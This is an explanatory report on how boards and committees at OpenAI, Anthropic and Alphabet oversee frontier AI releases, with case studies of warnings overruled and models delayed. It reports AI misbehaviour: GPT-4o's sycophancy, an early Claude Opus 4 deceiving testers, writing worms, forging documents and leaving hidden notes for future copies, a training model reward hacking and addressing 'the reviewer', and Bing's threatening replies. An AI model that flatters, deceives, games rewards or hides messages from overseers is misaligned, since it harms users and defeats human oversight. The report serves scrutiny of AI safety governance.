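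A less conspicuous clause in the memorandum, which could matter more, requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So on paper, the committee could ask for a few engineers of its own and have them repeat a test.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI that can see only public information, found no evidence that the Foundation had any dedicated staff for overseeing the PBC. The Foundation's directors work part-time, and reading a long safety report critically takes a lot of time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the PBC "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body with a veto over model launches, though he was answering a question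 about safety research, so one shouldn't read too much into it. OpenAI could settle the staffing question by publishing how many people work for the committee.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why it matters what the SSC is told and when. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation about two weeks earlier and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the SSC. A power to halt releases would not have helped, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything, and a general power over development would have helped only if the committee had heard about the activity in time.

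### Who sits on the committee

Until September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Altman sits on both. So when the Foundation supervises the PBC, most of its directors are checking decisions they share responsibility for as PBC directors. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors who joined in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. That doesn't necessarily affect their judgement, but neither is an obvious choice for a board that wants distance from the business.

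The overlap has some advantages, since directors of the PBC hear about a product earlier, and a separate board that learned everything second-hand might be easier to mislead. The attorneys general seem to have settled for a compromise, requiring that within a year at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Paul Christiano appears to meet that condition. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is joining the Foundation's board and the SSC, and is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

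Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. In a footnote to its announcement, the Foundation writes that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations. This recusal applies only to his government work, so he can still take part in OpenAI's decisions on the SSC, as he was appointed to do. But the government loses one of its best-known experts for the work it hired him to do.

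In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% over the next three years. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. In the discussion below the statement, he added that he owns no OpenAI equity. The committee now has a member who can read a technical report sceptically, but he is only one member and can judge only the reports he sees.

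### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic instead put part of the power outside the board, in its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust holds a special class of shares whose only real use is to elect and remove directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it planned for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and a majority within four years. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The directors they have chosen include Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix.

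The trust therefore has indirect power over the chief executive through the directors, who can dismiss him. But choosing a director does not give the trustees the right to instruct that director about a particular model.

The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the trust one direct power over decisions. When Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what other companies' models already create, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report that contains the argument, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Requiring the trust's approval as well is sensible because a company can be tempted to excuse its own risks by pointing to what others are doing.

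However, this requirement doesn't apply if Anthropic argues that a model's risk is low in absolute terms. Staff who write the report therefore have some influence over whether it needs approval, because they choose which argument to rely on. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board to sign off on every model above a certain level of ability, which would close most of this gap.

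Anthropic extended the trust's powers in April 2026. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company must brief it regularly. Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, so the trustees can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly but can't appoint their own. The trust has a better-defined way than OpenAI's committee to get a second opinion on what management tells it, but much less power to act on that opinion. The published summary of these changes doesn't give it any power to halt a release.

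Critics have doubted whether the trust could survive a serious conflict with investors. Anthropic disclosed in its announcement that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety commitments, objected that the company hadn't published the agreement or the size of the majority, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a few large shareholders would be enough to make such changes.

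Anthropic explained that the trust is an experiment and that someone has to be able to correct any mistakes it might contain. It added that the required majority rises as the trust gains power, which makes the trust harder to remove. That's a reasonable design, because it would be reckless for a company to give a handful of people permanent control under untested rules. But whether a supermajority is a real obstacle depends on how large it is and who owns the voting shares. It also depends on what the founders and employees, who presumably own many of those shares, would do in a dispute that was lowering their value.

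### Alphabet's board

The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has the ordinary powers of a corporate board, including replacing the chief executive. Its Audit and Compliance Committee oversees the company's major risks. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each and together control a majority of the votes, so in practice they can choose the directors.

In 2024 some shareholders proposed writing AI oversight into the committee's charter. Alphabet's board recommended voting against the proposal, and it failed. The directors may well discuss AI often already, given how much of the business now depends on it. But Google hasn't published any rule about when the board must hear that a model has crossed a threshold, or about who could bring an objection to the board.

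| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | SSC, mostly from leadership; its chair also attends PBC board meetings | Board; LTBT through regular briefings and outside reviews | Alphabet's board; no published rule for risky models |
| Reverse a decision | "The Board", under the framework; SSC can require mitigations | Board; LTBT can refuse a report that relies on marginal risk | Alphabet's board; no published procedure |
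| Delay a release | SSC | Board; no general power for the LTBT | Alphabet's board; no published procedure |
| Replace the chief executive | PBC board; the Foundation can replace its directors | Board; the LTBT elects some of its members | Alphabet's board |

### What the law expects a board to find out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts require directors to make some effort to learn about serious risks. This duty of oversight goes back to the 1996 *Caremark* ruling, which concerned a health-care company that had paid around $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information.

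Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors can breach the duty in two ways. They can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can have one and consciously ignore its reports. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and for two decades nearly all such lawsuits failed at an early stage.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made lawsuits over board oversight more of a threat. Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about contamination for years. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers had to pass such warnings on. Blue Bell replied that it had to follow government food-safety rules and that managers reported to the board about operations. The Delaware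 Supreme Court didn't think that was enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and the board needed its own way of monitoring it. The court let the lawsuit go ahead.

The Boeing case of 2021 is closer to an AI company's situation, since it involved a complicated product, pressure from a competitor and engineers who knew things the directors didn't. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a new piece of flight software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

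Stockholders sued the directors, and the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the main claim. On the facts alleged, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee focused on financial risks. The board didn't discuss safety regularly. Managers mentioned it when they chose to, often in reports mostly about production and sales. Employees' safety complaints had no established way to reach the directors. The court also found it plausible that the board had ignored a clear warning after the first crash, when it accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe.

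The court had to treat these allegations as true at that stage, and the case never went to trial. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Still, the ruling makes it risky for a board to rely on whatever management happens to mention. Severe misuse or loss of control is arguably as central to a frontier model developer as crashes are to an aircraft maker, so a court might well treat it as mission critical too, though none seems to have decided the question yet.

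OpenAI's board already has a committee with safety as its main task and regular reports to read, which Boeing's board lacked, so the first kind of claim would be hard to win. The second kind, about ignored warnings, would depend on what the committee heard and when. The duty also requires only a good-faith effort to stay informed, not a wise decision. The lawsuit is about harm to the corporation, so in Boeing's case the settlement money went to Boeing, and the passengers' families had to bring their own claims.

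### November 2023

OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board used the most drastic of the four powers on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. He was chief executive again five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The directors who dismissed Altman have said they lacked reliable information. One of them, Helen Toner, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. In 2026, in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose, Ilya Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for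 about a year before the vote. Sutskever was a director and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time of the vote. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, told the same court that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth.

Altman disputes this picture and spent his testimony rebutting the criticism of his leadership, Fortune (2026) reported. Asked whether he was trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", but conceded that there had surely been times when he hadn't told the truth, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had been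 entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct hadn't required it. OpenAI didn't publish the full report.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. A board can lose trust in a chief executive when no single product is dangerous, because it thinks it isn't getting straight answers. Since the board depends on the chief executive for information, that is a serious safety problem in itself, even if no particular model prompted the vote.

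The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't sustain the decision because more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Many of those employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company staying intact. Sutskever signed the letter even though he had voted for the dismissal. He, Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted for it, lost their board seats, while Altman was back on the board within four months.

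I think a single case is too little to show that nobody can dismiss a popular chief executive of an AI company, whatever the documents allow. In that case, the board gave the staff almost no explanation and had not prepared its main investor. A board with a written record of misleading reports might have held out. But the employees would still have had the same financial interest, and a director who remembers that week has good reason to hesitate. The narrower powers are probably easier to use, since few engineers would resign over a two-week delay.

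### Has a board ever reversed a mitigation decision?

The best evidence that a board committee has intervened comes from Kolter's testimony in the same lawsuit. He said that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that at other times its questions or requests for more data had held up a release. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the court transcript, adds that Kolter reported no pushback.

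The two delays are some evidence against a claim by Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen. In 2025 he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). But Kolter didn't give the dates or the reasons in the published excerpts, and the word "requested" is odd because the committee can order a delay. It isn't clear whether the chief executive had already approved those launches, or whether the company changed any safeguards as a result.

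According to public testimony, a committee has delayed models, but there is apparently no public record of an AI company's board overturning a specific decision about mitigations. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems explained why, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* doesn't mention the board. There is also no known case of Anthropic's board or trust refusing to approve a Risk Report.

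A board with few or no reversals on record may be working well, because executives don't propose what they know it would reject, or it may never look closely. The attorneys general required OpenAI to report publicly each year on progress towards its mission, but their conditions don't require it to disclose when the SSC has stepped in.

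## When did testers' concerns fail to stop a release?

In several documented cases, people had doubts about a model, or about how little time they had to test it, and the company released it anyway. There is no public evidence that any of these doubts reached a board before the release. The best-documented case concerns a chatbot that flattered people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people instead of answering honestly. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

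OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. It ran automated tests of things like maths, coding and personality. It also ran safety tests, which could block a launch but dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and habits with those of everyone else. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".

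The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily. Only the vibe check went badly, and OpenAI confirms that some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off.

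Accounts differ on how clearly the testers raised their concerns. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

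Both accounts could be true if the testers talked about flattery among themselves but put something vaguer in their formal feedback. What they formally reported matters for judging the decision, because a manager can do very little with "it feels off", whereas OpenAI's own guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged flattery.

Neither account mentions a formal recommendation to delay the launch. OpenAI's account doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group either. This is unsurprising, because that group deals with severe harm and few people would have considered flattery a severe harm. So the testers had no advisory group to argue for a delay based on their unease.

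OpenAI hasn't named the person who decided to launch the update. It writes only that "we" decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT that year, was overseeing the update, but not that he made the decision.

Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. OpenAI responded on the night of Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

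OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, and described its answers as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. It didn't replace the model until August, with GPT-5, which was less validating.

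Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. HH is unlikely to explain most of these cases, because it was available for only about four days. But the cases suggest that excessive validation, which the testers had noticed in HH, can be dangerous for vulnerable people as well as annoying.

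### Why good numbers beat a correct hunch

OpenAI has called the launch "the wrong call", and its own description of the update helps explain how the mistake happened.

The test results in favour of the launch were not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make a model more likely to repeat the kind of answer that scored well. For this update, it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably pushed the model towards flattery. The model then did well in an A/B test that also counted thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI took this as evidence that the model was good.

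OpenAI also had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although a researcher had described the risk in 2021 and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI was working on one but hadn't finished it. Without a score from such a test, the testers had only their impressions to set against the A/B results.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI hasn't said how many users were in its A/B test, but if there were 10,000, about seven would have shown such signs. Even if the new model had made all seven much worse, the average rating would hardly have moved, and some of them might have given the model a thumbs-up.

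Finally, the launch rules gave measured results more weight than testers' judgement. A failed safety test could block a launch, but problems with a model's personality could not. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". This wording implies that launching was the default and that testers had to justify withholding the update.

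OpenAI had some reason to release the update despite the testers' concerns. Staff who spend years shaping a chatbot's tone will dislike some changes that everyone else enjoys, and a company that let each of them block a release would release very little. But OpenAI could have held the update for a few days and asked the testers to find out what felt off. The old version worked, so a short delay would have done little harm.

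The software developer Simon Willison drew much the same lesson, writing that the "biggest miss" was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, unreliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before the general release. These changes fix the weakness that let HH through. But OpenAI also promised to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch" without saying who would approve it.

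The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This didn't break the new rule, but the next person who had to weigh a tester's bad feeling against good usage figures would also have a usage target to meet.

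### GPT-4 in India

In the sycophancy case, the company heard a warning and overruled it. In late 2022, Microsoft gave users in India an early version of GPT-4 before the responsible reviewers had looked at it, so the reviewers had no chance to warn anyone.

The reviewers were the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. If a model reached certain capability thresholds, the board was supposed to review it before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft wrote this description after the Indian trial, so the rule may have been looser when the trial began.

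Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it (*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). In 2024, Microsoft first told The New York Times that the Indian tests hadn't used OpenAI's models, but then acknowledged small trials with an early version of GPT-4 that the board hadn't reviewed beforehand.

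It isn't publicly known who at Microsoft approved the trial, or whether anyone at OpenAI knew about it in advance. Somewhat more is known about what OpenAI's directors heard, though from weaker evidence. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who relied on insiders. By that account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about the Indian trial.

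Toner has said that such inaccurate information made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well the safety processes worked. OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept returning to these issues, according to Fortune (2024), and pointed to the outside review of Altman's dismissal. That reply addressed why the directors dismissed him, but not whether he had told them accurate information about the safety reviews.

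Campbell objected because OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", though she didn't think the model in India had posed a huge risk. One argument against her view is that reviewing every small trial beforehand takes time that reviewers could spend on more dangerous models. A company can deal with that by exempting small trials in advance. But a product team that skips the review is deciding for itself that the model is safe enough, which was the board's job.

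### A disputed exemption

Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified about what seems to be a separate episode, a dispute over whether a new model needed the safety board's review. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared the model to skip the review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

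Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu sobre padrões* (2026) reports that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that his account didn't match Altman's. Her testimony alone doesn't show whether Altman was lying or had misunderstood his lawyers.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness for Musk, was asked to assume that this was true. He said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Schizer had no firsthand knowledge of what had happened.

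Shivon Zilis, another former director, backed Toner's complaint that nobody had told the board about the launch of ChatGPT. She testified that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" about this, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Several of these witnesses have interests of their own. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Murati now runs a competitor to OpenAI. But Murati also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, so a grudge against him doesn't fully explain her testimony. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's shift toward profit, so we can't infer from the verdict whether the testimony about safety reviews was accurate.

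### OpenAI's warning to Microsoft

A few months after the Indian trial, OpenAI staff advised Microsoft to go slowly in building GPT-4 into Bing. They expected the model to give inaccurate and unpredictable answers if Microsoft moved too quickly. Warren summarised the Wall Street Journal's report of this warning for The Verge in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*.

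Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023. In long conversations it made threatening comments, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

The people who knew most about the model's weaknesses worked for OpenAI, the supplier, but Microsoft, the customer, decided when to launch. OpenAI's staff could advise Microsoft but couldn't give it orders. The joint safety board might have solved this problem, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone brought the warning to it.

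### One week to test GPT-4o

By May 2024 OpenAI had its *Preparedness Framework*, and the original GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. This time employees complained about the testing itself. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in a report republished by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The testers had to fit the evaluations into a single week, and OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

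A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week had been enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model arrived.

He had also discussed the tight schedule with Murati and other leaders in April. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a good idea because a bad result would no longer have meant cancelling the launch, so it would have been easier for evaluators to report one and for leaders to accept it.

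But the plan depended on someone recognising an alarming result in time. The preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Even if testers finish every planned test in a week, the advisers may still have too little time to notice something odd and ask for another test.

OpenAI released the model on schedule, and nothing in the public record suggests that the rushed tests missed a severe danger. Many employees had expected the model to pass, but they were dismayed that the company had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

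Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. He had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his remark suggests that the problem was older.

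OpenAI's spokesperson said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged the launch had been stressful. She said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" the preparedness representative recalled.

Less than a year later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Staff and outside testers now had days to examine a model, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

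That may well be true of tests that a computer can run overnight. It's less convincing for tests that require people to think of new ways to misuse a model, because they try fewer when the deadline is shorter. If the newspaper's report was accurate, it is also hard to reconcile with the promise of more time.

### Safety reports that came after the launch

Companies usually describe their tests of a major model in a public safety report, often called a "system card". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025, before publishing its safety report. The safety report came out about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report and told journalists that the model didn't need its own because it wasn't a frontier model.

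Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in March 2025 and published the model's safety document about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release had been experimental.

If a company publishes its test report after launching a model, outside experts can't point out a missing test while the company can still easily run it. Calling the release "experimental" doesn't help them much if anyone can already use the model. A late report doesn't necessarily mean the company tested late, since the evaluators may have finished weeks earlier and had only the report left to write.

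### Where the warnings stopped

Nobody is known to have issued a warning that the late reports delayed, so the table leaves them out.

| Case | Where the warning stopped | How solid the account is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Below the evaluators: the trial began before the review, so there was no finding to pass up | Microsoft confirmed the unreviewed trial; Hagey reports what the directors heard |
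| GPT-4 in Bing, 2023 | At Microsoft, which controlled the launch | Reported by the press |
| Testing of GPT-4o, 2024 | With the leaders who had set the date; the advisory group got little time | OpenAI confirms the tight schedule but denies cutting corners |
| Shorter testing, 2025 | Not known | Reported by the press; OpenAI says it became more efficient |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | With whoever approved the launch | OpenAI confirms it; accounts differ on how clearly the testers spoke |

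These cases are a poor guide to how often companies overrule their testers, because such disputes become public mainly when something goes wrong. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT was flattering them, so OpenAI had to explain itself within days. The Indian trial is not known to have harmed anyone, and its details came out only through a journalist's book, former employees and a lawsuit. If a company ignores a warning about a danger that users can't see, and no accident follows, outsiders may never hear of it.

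The same bias can make testers seem more accurate than they are. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its apology, but it hasn't published how often its experts thought an update felt slightly off and were wrong.

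## When did test results delay, restrict or stop a model?

An outside evaluator advised against deploying an early version of an Anthropic model. Anthropic changed the model and released it less than a month after OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed, restricted or withheld several more models, and both stopped some of their training. They did so in response to test results or, in some cases, after a model had already broken into someone else's computers.

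### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Apollo Research tested whether an early version of Claude Opus 4 would deceive people in pursuit of a goal from its instructions. It did so so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either publicly or to its own staff. The model had tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

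Anthropic's own testers had found a related problem in early versions, which too readily followed harmful instructions in the system prompt. The company discovered that it had accidentally left out some training data meant to prevent this, and trained the model further. According to the safety report Anthropic published with the model, its own tests then showed that both problems had largely gone.

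Apollo's advice was fairly easy to follow. Apollo had objected to an unfinished version, so Anthropic could fix the problem with more training without cancelling anything. Anthropic also judged for itself whether the fix had worked.

Anthropic's rules required its ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. This didn't prove that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule that out. On 22 May, eight days after loosening the ASL-3 security standard, it released the model with the ASL-3 protections, which included filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security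 against theft.

The version of the policy in force at the time required the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, to make this decision together. Outsiders can therefore tell who was accountable for it, which is harder in the later cases.

### Interruptions before the summer of 2026

Anthropic interrupted its own work at least twice in early 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. These were signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training without properly doing the task. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the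 tasks that had encouraged these habits and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It had been producing new environments faster than it could vet them. It had also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. During the freeze Anthropic flagged over 10% of its environments for faults and reinstated them only after fixing them.

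No public scandal forced either step. However, Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. The company suspects such flaws contributed to the incidents it disclosed that summer.

Anthropic doesn't name the people who ordered the rollback or the freeze, but it credits its security team with starting a company-wide effort in early April to strengthen its defences against theft and attack. For this effort, it reassigned about 150 product engineers and paused most new product features. The engineers' teams could return only after meeting set criteria, and most had done so by early summer.

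OpenAI had also acted on uncertain evidence in February, when it began treating a model as having "High" ability in cybersecurity, its first in that category. In June, after OpenAI had shown US officials its plans for the GPT-5.6 models and what they could do, the officials asked it to start with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI did so, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

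### The training pause after the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it attributed its slower pace to both the break-in and early test results for Astra, its next big model. Two weeks later, it described the pause only as following the break-in.

The company hasn't published the dates of the two-week pause or named anyone who ordered it. It announced the pause only after it had ended, so outsiders had no chance to ask whether the company was resuming too early.

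OpenAI wrote that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting for stricter security. The company moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems first. This was sensible, because pausing safety research as well makes it harder to learn whether training can safely resume.

OpenAI restarted the largest of the paused runs on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It had wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended and that its safeguards worked. In these announcements, it described the kinds of requirement it had introduced, such as stronger isolation from the internet, but didn't give a score or test that the largest run had to pass. It also didn't name the person who decided that the evidence was good enough.

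### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to release in 27 days

The decision about Astra began with tests. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had run the tests "over the past few days" and reached its conclusion "last night", so the public warning came within about a day of the decision.

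OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The pause had a basis in the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) presumably took part, since it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the announcement identifies the decision-maker only as "we".

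Meanwhile OpenAI relaxed its restrictions on older models for some customers. Three days later it released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted security specialists (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Many defenders had complained that AI models refused legitimate requests. Under a programme called Daybreak, some could now use GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, without its usual filters against cyberattacks. There was a good argument for this, since defenders who find flaws now can repair them before models like Astra become common. But it also made vetting customers more important.

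Over the next three weeks the evidence about Astra became stronger. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that instead.

So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two "zero-day" flaws, meaning ones the software's makers didn't know about.

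OpenAI's experts also let Astra attack a well-protected web browser without hints. It had a working attack after 29 hours, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

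Results from outside testing were less clear. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber abilities, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

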